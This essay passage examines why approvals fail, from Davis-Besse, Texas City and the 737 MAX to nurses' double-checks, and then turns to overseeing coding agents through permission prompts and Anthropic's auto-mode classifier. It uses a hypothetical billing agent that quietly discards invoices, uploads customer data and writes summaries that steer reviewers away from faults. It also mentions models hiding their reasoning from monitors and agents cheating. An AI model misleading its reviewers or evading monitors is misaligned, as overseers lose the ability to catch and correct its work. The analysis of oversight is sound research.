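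Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information. In 2003 the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to inspect the bare metal of their lids and test the tubes by ultrasound or similar methods, at intervals that depended on the risk. In 2010, such tests at Davis-Besse found cracks in the replacement lid's tubes, and the company repaired about a third of the tubes before restarting.

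### The initials at Texas City

At Davis-Besse, the regulator relied on the company's account of old inspections. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, a supervisor signed off on checks that he had reason to know were unfinished.

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit after about a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a 170-foot tower for hours while a valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. The tower overfilled, and liquid and vapour erupted from a vent stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near contractors' trailers, and injured 180.

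BP's rules for the refinery required a safety review with a series of signatures before a restart like this one, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 account. Managers had to confirm that the equipment was ready, that the crew had gone through the start-up procedure and that everyone not needed had left the area. The review never took place because the safety coordinator for that part of the refinery didn't know the rule applied, so the trailers stayed occupied.

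The start-up procedure also called for technicians to test the unit's alarms and instruments. They tested some, then a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up and there was no time for the rest. A supervisor then initialled the procedure to record the checks as complete.

The crew needed those instruments to know how full the tower was, but its level gauge covered only a short span near the bottom and could not measure liquid above that. At 1:04 p.m., about a quarter of an hour before the explosion, the gauge showed a level just under 8 feet and falling. The Board later calculated that the real level was 158 feet. One high-level alarm had sounded in the night, and the crew had kept filling. A separate alarm, meant to sound at a slightly higher level, did not work. Completing the tests might well have exposed that fault, but the crew might have kept filling even if both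 alarms had sounded.

Several people could have stopped the start-up. At a meeting that morning, managers learned that the storage tanks for the heavy liquid were nearly full and decided not to go ahead with the start-up, but nobody told the crew. The experienced day supervisor left before eleven because of a family emergency, and nobody with his knowledge of the unit replaced him. The operator at the control panel was also running two other units.

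The Board described a "check the box" habit at the refinery, in which people completed safety paperwork even when they had not met the requirements. Managers also took comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, which was weak evidence about whether a tower might overflow.

Afterwards, the oil industry's standards body published guidance on keeping trailers away from hazardous units. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began a programme of refinery inspections in 2007. It told its inspectors to check practices as well as paperwork, because refineries typically had extensive safety documents but followed them poorly.

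### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed minutes after take-off, killing 346 people. In each aircraft, software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017.

Boeing employees carried out much of that approval on the FAA's behalf. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own staff judge whether parts of a design meet the rules. Aviation authorities around the world delegate in similar ways, because manufacturers employ most of the specialists. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, with about two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

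The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions, found that the FAA at first delegated about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the work went on. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too.

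Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. During this period, flight tests showed that the aircraft did not handle acceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions too. It did not update its certification plans to describe this substantial change.

FAA pilots testing the aircraft in the summer of 2016 knew about the change, according to *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, The Columbian's article on a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The engineers who had to certify the system did not learn of it, Courthouse News reports from the inspector general's earlier timeline. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS among them and, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps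 Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, presented it as a modification of an existing system that adjusts the tail.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from Boeing's submissions how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the tail. Boeing had updated the previous 737 model's documents instead of writing new ones, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis, but the summary came too late for the agency to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

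One of the assumptions was about how quickly a pilot would respond. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it a little over one degree (0.27 × 4) before the pilot corrected it. Boeing judged that a pilot could easily overcome this.

The review team found no studies to support the four seconds. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which failure is coming. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. The calculation also covers only one activation, but as the FAA (2020) later explained, MCAS reset itself whenever the pilot used the trim switch and then released it, and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft of the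 pilots' manual, so the FAA group that decided on training did not fully understand it either.

The review team traced the failure to the FAA's limited awareness of MCAS and limited involvement in its certification, which left the agency unable to assess Boeing's work independently. The team wrote that with adequate engagement and oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". Members believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is an informed guess, but it is plausible because using a second sensor was a familiar remedy and Boeing later adopted it.

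Boeing's delegated engineers could also have objected, but the company's procedures required them to try to settle a problem internally before they went to the FAA. The review also found signs that they worked under undue pressure. The inspector general had found undue pressure on delegated staff at Boeing during the same years, but none of those findings related directly to the MAX, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

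Investigators also disagree about what to conclude from compliance with the process. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the process led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, concludes that two crashes by a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. It also accuses the FAA of having become too close to Boeing.

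A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency has checked assumptions about how people will respond.

### The door plug that nobody recorded opening

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a door-sized panel that fills an exit the airline doesn't need. Eight people had minor injuries and the pilots landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to four missing bolts.

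The bolts had been in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff recorded a problem with five rivets next to the plug. To replace the rivets, workers from the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, needed the plug opened, which meant removing the bolts.

Boeing's rules required a removal record for opening the plug, listing each step needed to put it back and the accompanying inspections. On 17 September, a manager's discussion of the job ended with a note that any removal had to be "written first". Somebody opened the plug the next morning without writing a record. The only member of the door team with experience of opening these plugs was on leave. None of the workers investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened it.

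Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no door specialists were on duty. At about 6:39 p.m., a Boeing employee texted colleagues a photograph that shows the closed plug with no bolts in the three positions visible. An experienced door worker who looked closely at it could have stopped the aircraft from leaving the factory, but the employees were texting about refitting the cabin interior.

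The next day, a quality inspector gave the final approval for work in that area. She later told investigators that she did not look at the aircraft for this approval. She had checked that each step related to the rivets had a signature. There was no step for the bolts, because nobody had created the removal record. The wall panels were already on by then, so looking at the aircraft might not have revealed the problem.

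The fault was hard to see on the finished aircraft. During earlier flights the plug gradually moved up by fractions of an inch, and the NTSB found that a pilot's routine walk around the aircraft would not have revealed this movement.

Boeing's instruction on removing parts made a mistake of this kind more likely. It was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. The company's records contained 62 openings or removals of door plugs since 2018, each with its removal record. A search of the records can't find an opening that nobody recorded, so these cases don't show that workers usually followed the rule.

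### The FAA's move from audits to inspections

Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee in June 2024 that his agency had been "too focused on paperwork audits and not focused enough on inspections". When asked why no FAA inspector had noticed the work on the plug, he said the agency had been concentrating on auditing Boeing's internal quality programmes, according to ABC News' *The head of the FAA says his agency was too hands-off*.

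More time on the factory floor would not by itself have fixed the FAA's failure to connect related cases. According to the NTSB, the FAA carried out 76 audits at Renton in the year to September 2023, including 53 audits of products. Together they produced 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the instruction on removing parts. Yet between 2018 and 2023, Boeing had told the FAA of nine problems involving that instruction, and the FAA had found seven more. FAA inspectors told investigators that they knew of the instruction's history, but the agency's planning and record systems did not bring the cases together, and it destroyed records of closed violations after five years.

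After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month, sent more inspectors to Boeing and Spirit, and began auditing at critical points in production. Roll Call's *FAA’s Whitaker says agency ‘too hands off’ on Boeing* reports that about three dozen inspectors were at the companies' sites by June 2024. Five had covered 737 production when workers opened the plug. The FAA continued its audits alongside the added inspections. Boeing added its own inspections at nine critical points of assembly, and it no longer moves an aircraft along the line with key work unfinished unless staff have assessed the risk.

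The evidence that this works is still thin. A senator told the hearing that an FAA audit soon after the accident found 97 failures to meet requirements at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. A closer look evidently finds more problems, but that doesn't show that fewer now reach customers. In autumn 2025, the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month and let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for its aircraft. Those decisions reflect the agency's confidence in the company. Better evidence would be a fall in the faults airlines find after delivery, or in the repair hours Boeing now tracks for each aircraft.

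Inspecting more finished aircraft would have been an inefficient way to find the missing bolts. The FAA's emergency order after the accident affected 171 aircraft, and operators found the bolts in place on every other aircraft whose inspection the FAA could confirm. An inspector who opened the wall panels of 17 aircraft chosen at random would have had about a one in ten chance of picking the faulty one. Problems with removal records were more common, so an inspector who watched repairs and asked for the records would have had a better chance of finding the weakness that led to the fault.

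### What separated these approvals from real reviews

| Approval | What the approver relied on | What could have exposed the fault | Who decided whether anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | The company's account of earlier inspections | Clearing the deposits and looking at the metal | The NRC asked, and the company chose how to answer |
| Texas City | Initials beside a list of checks | Testing the remaining alarms | Supervisors in charge of the start-up |
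| 737 MAX | Summaries spread across several documents | Analysing MCAS as a whole, with a faulty sensor | Boeing, through what it called significant, and the FAA, through what it delegated |
| Door plug | Signatures on the recorded steps | Looking at the plug before the panels went on | Whoever opened the plug |

In each case, the approver relied on a statement from the people whose work needed approval and had nothing independent to check it against. Not all of the statements were dishonest. The quality inspector at Renton checked a set of signatures that may all have been accurate, but none of them covered the bolts.

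The last column matters as much, because a review has to start before it can find anything. In three of the cases, the people doing the work could prevent a review from starting by leaving out a record, skipping the review or describing a change as minor. The billing engineer would be in the FAA's position if they read closely only the changes that the agent called important, since the agent might describe the code that discards second invoices as tidying up. A company can avoid this by requiring a person to review every change to the invoicing code, whatever the agent calls it. It could enforce the rule through the system that stores the code, which can detect edits whether or not the agent reports them.

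Approvers also need to recognise what they see. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse had the photographs, and the employees at Renton had a picture of the plug without its bolts. Someone who knew what leaking boric acid or an unbolted plug looked like might have reacted.

Refusal would also have been expensive. Shutting Davis-Besse early would have cost its owner weeks of electricity sales, and stopping at Texas City would have delayed a unit that had already been out of service for a month. An approver facing such costs tends to ask for proof of danger before refusing, when the person seeking approval should have to show that the work is safe. The NRC's inspector general criticized the agency's staff for this.

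### A review that found another fault in the 737 MAX

The FAA's second examination of MCAS is a good test of these features because the aircraft, manufacturer and regulator were the same. After grounding the MAX in March 2019, the agency kept every decision about the MCAS changes for itself. More than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on the review full time. The review lasted more than 22 months and took more than 60,000 hours.

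Boeing first focused on when MCAS would switch on and reset. The FAA widened the work to include how MCAS fitted into the larger system that adjusts the stabiliser on the tail. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the safety analysis of the whole system, they found a fault that had played no part in either crash. In extremely rare circumstances, a failure in a flight control computer could move the stabiliser the wrong way, and the crew would have to react in time to keep control. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers and stops a wrong command, so that safety no longer depends on how quickly a pilot responds.

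This review had most of the features that the earlier approval lacked. The reviewers saw the whole system, and the FAA decided what to examine and had the staff to understand the answers. The FAA could also easily refuse, because the aircraft were already grounded and would stay grounded until it agreed. But the review was partly a study of documents, which suggests that Whitaker's distinction between paperwork and inspection matters less than whether the examination could expose the fault, as both reading a complete analysis and looking at a bolt can.

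The case is limited as evidence, partly because the account comes from the FAA, which had a reputation to repair. Boeing took part in finding the fault, so the review doesn't show that the reviewer must be independent. The features of the review all changed at once, as did the amount of public attention, so it's impossible to tell which change made the difference. Regulators also couldn't spend 60,000 hours on every software change.

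The rivets beside the Alaska Airlines door plug were a less serious problem on the same aircraft in the same month. A mechanic working for Spirit stamped them as replaced when nobody had replaced them, because he had confused the aircraft with another one. On 8 September 2023, Spirit accepted the damage as it was. Three days later, Boeing staff withdrew that acceptance and insisted on new rivets. The rivets had an open record that somebody at Boeing had to agree to close, but the plug's bolts had no such record. Somebody opened the plug because of the rivet correction, so a review that caught one fault made a worse one possible, and nobody reviewed the repair as a whole.

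## How much a second check is worth in numbers

If the billing company doesn't fully trust one reviewer, it might ask a second engineer to approve every change the first has accepted. The benefit depends on how often each engineer misses a fault and whether they tend to miss the same ones. Nuclear risk analysts have long estimated both.

### How often a checker misses an error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make mistakes, so that a plant's risk calculations cover its operators as well as its pumps and valves. Many of its figures come from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann drafted for the NRC in 1980 and completed in 1983. According to Boring and Gertman's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (2016), the handbook's method is the most widely used of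 its kind, and its data come from reactor control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates.

An analyst splits a job into small steps and looks up the chance of an error at each. If someone checks the step, the analyst multiplies that chance by the chance that the checker misses the error. Suppose an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position 3 times in 1,000, and a checker misses one such error in 10. The valve then stays in the wrong position 3 times in 10,000.

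Swain and Guttmann's 1983 edition gives these estimates for checkers:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check, using written material such as a checklist | 10% |
| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| One-off check by someone alerted to a possible problem | 5% |
| Check with active participation, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second check of the same routine task | 50% |
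| Check of equipment that affects the checker's own safety | 0.1% |

These are middle estimates. Swain and Guttmann attached an uncertainty factor of five, so the rate for a routine check with a checklist could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50 per cent.

An engineer who reads the billing agent's thirty lines, with no written statement of what each customer should pay, is doing something like the routine check without written material. An engineer who sets up a test customer and inspects the resulting invoices is taking an active part. By the handbook's figures, the second engineer would miss a twentieth as many errors as the first.

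The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did far worse, leaving 43 of 71 silent defects (61 per cent) unfixed. This is probably because they had to choose their own tests. When a technician measures a pressure at a plant, somebody has already worked out that the pressure matters and what it should be.

### When both checkers make the same mistake

Two checkers are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. Appendix B requires nuclear inspectors to be independent in a different sense, free from cost and schedule pressure. An inspector who is free from that pressure can still repeat a colleague's mistake after reading the colleague's report.

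Swain and Guttmann used five levels of dependence between checkers. Each formula gives the chance that the second checker misses an error the first has already missed, where *N* is the second checker's chance of missing an error if the two checks were independent.

| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses the error |
|---|---|
| Zero | *N* |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 |
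| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 |
| Complete | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of two cases, one in which the second checker is certain to repeat the first checker's mistake and one in which the second checker works as if alone. The certain repeat has a weight of one half under high dependence and one in 20 under low dependence. An excellent second checker who would miss only 1 per cent of errors alone therefore misses about 6 per cent under low dependence, 15 per cent under moderate and 50 per cent under high, counting only errors the first checker missed. Swain and Guttmann chose the weights by judgement rather than by measuring how people behave, so the formulas are a disciplined way of being sceptical about a second check.

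The analyst still has to choose the level. Boring and Gertman's course includes worksheets for SPAR-H, a simplified method based on the handbook. The worksheets set the level partly by who acts, when and where. Dependence is complete if the same crew performs two actions close together in time and in the same place. It is moderate if a different crew performs the second action soon after the first, and low if a different crew performs it later. The worksheets also require at least moderate dependence for a third error in a row and at least high dependence for a fourth. Swain and Guttmann were stricter about routine checks and gave no credit for any checker beyond the second.

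Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, distinguish positive dependence, in which one error makes another more likely, from negative dependence, in which an error leads to a success. For example, a reviewer who has just watched a colleague approve a bad change might check the next one more carefully, as programmers seemed to do briefly after a visible failure. The five formulas can't represent negative dependence, because none gives a figure below *N*.

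### Two reviewers and 10,000 changes

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 code changes and 200 of them (2 per cent) are wrong. Each reviewer, working alone, would miss 61 per cent of the wrong ones. The first reviewer catches 78 and misses 122, so 1.22 per cent of the changes are still wrong. The table shows how many wrong changes remain after a second reviewer, and another column gives the results for reviewers who miss only 10 per cent.

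| Second reviewer | Wrong changes left if each reviewer misses 61% | Wrong changes left if each reviewer misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122 (1.22%) | 20 (0.20%) |
| Independent | 74 (0.74%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Low dependence | 77 (0.77%) | 3 (0.03%) |
| Moderate dependence | 81 (0.81%) | 5 (0.05%) |
| High dependence | 98 (0.98%) | 11 (0.11%) |
| Complete dependence | 122 (1.22%) | 20 (0.20%) |

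When each reviewer misses 61 per cent of faults, even a fully independent second reviewer leaves more than a third of them in place. High dependence between the two reviewers raises that share by about a third. When each reviewer misses 10 per cent, high dependence leaves more than five times as many faults as independence does. A company with good reviewers should therefore worry most about whether they are independent, while a company with weak ones should first help them find faults.

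At ten minutes a review, the second reviewer would need about 1,650 hours to read the 9,922 changes that the first accepted. That is about 35 hours for each extra wrong change caught if the reviewers are independent, and about 70 under high dependence. The company might do better with one stronger reviewer. Advanced programmers in the experiment missed 43 per cent of silent defects. At that rate, one such reviewer would leave 86 wrong changes, fewer than two average reviewers leave under high dependence, but the rate comes from only seven people.

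### How far to trust the example

The 2 per cent is invented, and the 61 per cent was measured on a different job. Silent defects are designed to pass the visible checks, whereas some of an agent's real mistakes would be easy to see. In four of the 43 failures, the programmer recognised the defect but didn't fix it. A reviewer who only had to refuse the change would have caught those, which lowers the rate to 55 per cent. On the other hand, participants knew that the checks were limited and had nothing else to do, unlike an engineer reviewing the fortieth change of the day.

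Even within the experiment, 71 attempts are too few for a precise figure. If we treat them as independent, the range is about 49 to 72 per cent, so one reviewer might leave between 0.98 and 1.44 per cent of changes wrong.

Boring and Gertman warn about borrowed error rates. The handbook puts errors in routine, repetitive tasks at 3 to 10 per 1,000 actions. At that rate, a concert pianist playing the 3,996 notes in the first movement of a Mozart concerto would play 12 to 40 wrong notes in every performance, too many to have a career.

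The example also assumes that every fault is equally hard to find. In one of the programming tasks, 3 of 12 people missed the defect, and in another, 11 of 12 did. If an agent produced only these two faults, in equal numbers, one reviewer would miss 58 per cent of them on average. Two reviewers who never communicate would both miss the easy fault about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25) and the hard one about 84 per cent of the time, or 45 per cent overall. The second reviewer would therefore miss 77 per cent of the faults that the first missed, because those are mostly the hard ones. This is close to the 79 per cent that the high-dependence formula gives. These tasks were the extremes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but keeping reviewers apart doesn't by itself make their misses independent.

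Finally, the table counts only wrong changes that get through. Reviewers also refuse good ones, and a second reviewer adds to those refusals.

### What nurses' double-checks achieved

Hospitals have long required second checks, especially for medicines where a mistake could be dangerous. In an independent double-check, two nurses each work out what the patient should receive without seeing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something that could influence the result, such as "this is 5 millilitres, can you check it?" Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life* (2024) explains that this can lead the second nurse to confirm what the first has said.

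Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in nine hospital wards (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
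| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses followed the rule for more than nine doses in ten, but almost never in the way that would make the second check most useful. Where the policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with one than without. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so the study found no clear benefit.

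The result was different for the other 1,577 doses, where nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses, a statistically significant difference. Nurses who choose to ask a colleague may be more careful anyway, or may ask when they have time, or when they are unsure and really want an answer. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

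It also can't settle whether independent double-checks work, because 36 of them are too few. It does suggest that requiring a second check is unlikely to produce an independent one unless the work is arranged to make independent checking easy. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, lists frequent interruptions, high workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It also warns that a record of a completed double-check doesn't show that the check was independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, staff recognised or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps.

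Other evidence on double-checking is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent, so they may largely have measured the value of primed checks.

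### Two reviewers and one summary

Two engineers who review the billing agent's change will probably both start with its summary, because it is short and tells them where to look. According to the summary, mid-month upgrades no longer cause a second charge. The first engineer tests an upgrade, sees one invoice and approves. The second, working alone a day later, does the same. Neither tests a customer who also buys an add-on, because the summary gives them no reason to.

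These engineers are dependent even though they never spoke, because the same summary primes both of them, much as one nurse primes another. SPAR-H's worksheets might rate their dependence as low, since they are different people working at different times. But the worksheets were designed for control-room crews, who don't usually get their account of the work from the system they are checking.

In a simple model, the summary steers every reader away from the fault in 44 of every 100 wrong changes, and readers miss 30 per cent of the faults in the rest. Each engineer then misses about 61 per cent overall, as in the earlier example. But the second engineer misses about 80 per cent of the faults that the first missed, almost exactly the figure from the high-dependence formula. The 44 per cent is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured the real figure for agents' summaries.

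The company can reduce this dependence by giving the second engineer different material. One engineer could review the code, while the other reads the customer's original complaint and, before seeing the agent's work, writes down what several kinds of customer should pay. Better still, the second engineer could compare invoices with the payment processor's ledger, which the agent didn't write.

An experiment with AI-written scientific code illustrates the value of combining different kinds of checks. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system in which changes must pass automated checks and an AI reviewer. Its developers planted 65 defects, and the checks together stopped 64. Without the AI reviewer, most of the defects got through, including some that the automated checks could not detect. The developers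 also tested 69 harmless changes, and the AI models that caught the most defects as reviewers also wrongly rejected the most harmless changes. The developers chose the defects themselves, so 64 out of 65 does not predict how many real mistakes the system would stop.

No arrangement of reviewers helps if the fault isn't in what they see. An engineer who reads only the thirty lines is certain to miss the upload of customer data, so *N* is 1. All five formulas then give 1, and adding more reviewers doesn't change that.

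### Credit for an operator who answers an alarm

Chemical and oil companies also estimate how much protection a person provides by acting while the process is running. In layer of protection analysis, analysts estimate how often something will start to go wrong, then reduce that figure for each safeguard that could stop it. They usually divide it by ten for an operator who responds to an alarm, which assumes that the operator fails one time in ten. A reviewer who misses 61 per cent of faults reduces them by a factor of only about 1.6, so it would take five such reviewers, each missing faults independently of the others, to match the operator.

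The tenfold credit has conditions:

- The alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure it is meant to reveal, or on another safeguard that the analysis already counts.
- It must call for a specific action, which a written procedure sets out.
- Somebody must always be there to respond, and must have trained for that alarm.
- The operator must have enough time to notice, decide and act. Many companies require at least ten minutes for an action from the control room, and longer if someone has to walk to a valve.

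An alarm that fails one of these tests may earn no credit. The Buncefield alarms that relied on the stuck gauge would have failed the first test.

The SPAR-H worksheets in Boring and Gertman's course show how quickly poor conditions can cancel the credit for a second check. They start with a 1 per cent chance that an operator misdiagnoses a problem. Barely adequate time and little experience or training each multiply that chance by 10, so together they raise it to 100 per cent (0.01 × 10 × 10). Missing or misleading instruments multiply it by 50, so an operator who relies on something like the valve light at Three Mile Island starts with a 50 per cent chance of misdiagnosis. Extra time cuts the chance to a tenth, but if the time is inadequate, failure is certain whatever the operator's skill.

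These multipliers come from nuclear control rooms, so they can't supply a failure rate for an engineer watching an AI agent, but the conditions for using them carry over more easily. An alert about the customer table comes too late for the engineer to stop the upload, so a careful analyst would not claim any reduction for it. If the network held every large transfer until someone approved it, the engineer would have time to act. The company could then claim a tenfold reduction only if the engineer had a rule for deciding which transfers to refuse and had practised applying it.

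## Permission prompts, machine monitors and outside evaluators

If the billing company's network held every large transfer until someone approved it, the protection would depend on that person reading the request. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval this way in its manual mode, and Anthropic has published data on how users respond.

### Users who approve 97 per cent of requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex. These are the company's data about its own product, and the approval rate doesn't prove the point, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a sound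 plan because they have thought of something they prefer.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline much like the one Parasuraman and colleagues found in people watching gauges. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live billing system.

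Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and these rules were often so broad that they covered almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reposted, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). They seem to have moved from approving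 each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was then the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

Interventions by Anthropic's engineers fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions would likely fall if the agent improved, but also if the engineers paid less attention.

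Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Approval figures record what people click, but not how they organise the rest of the job. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers and identified four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The billing engineer could do all four by withholding the payment credentials, agreeing with the agent how to reproduce the double charge, watching the commands and reading the thirty lines.

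The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. A reviewer who did that would miss the discarded invoices. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

These developers were well placed to do the job. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day for work. Twelve worked for the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers expect less experienced users to have more trouble. Interviews can't show how many faults the developers missed.

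Users of auto mode no longer approve each action, so they do more of the checking at the end. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready to review in the morning. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though some of the difference may come from heavier users adopting auto mode first. If an engineer who reviewed 40 changes a day now receives 50 and has no extra time, each change gets a fifth less time.

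### What a machine monitor reads

A machine monitor is an AI model that reads an agent's outputs or trace and flags suspect behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project the agent is working on, because the user can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting a sub-agent, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. When Anthropic described this system, the classifier was its model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

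The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and it also removes the results of earlier commands. As a result, if the agent cancels a job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or bypassing a review. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. When it blocks something, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts a person to decide. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

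The classifier should block the billing agent's upload of the customer table unless the company has listed the outside service as trusted. But it would never examine the code that discards legitimate invoices, because that code is an edit inside the project.

Other companies use similar arrangements. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a separate reviewer agent in OpenAI's Codex can give the final approval when an action needs one. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that the user is interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats that use its classifier.

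OpenAI's monitor for its own internal runs brings people in sooner, because it alerts staff under the 30-minute rule. Anthropic's classifier deliberately ignores the agent's reasoning, although reading agents' reasoning helped OpenAI's research monitors catch more cheating. Anthropic regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary, since a model might hide its reasoning but still take an action that breaks a rule.

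### The case for dropping approval of each action

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers.

| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped six more, raising the share to 89.6 per cent, but would have interrupted people dozens of times a session. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

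The classifier also decides before a command runs, so it could stop the ten-second upload that a person reading an alert would be too late to stop. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees.

Fixed limits on permissions, such as a blocked network route, are stronger still, because they work without anyone having to recognise a harmful action. A company could set these limits first, use a classifier for the actions they don't cover, and ask the engineer to review only the plan and the finished code. People push back on plans, but they couldn't approve four hundred separate steps with the same care.

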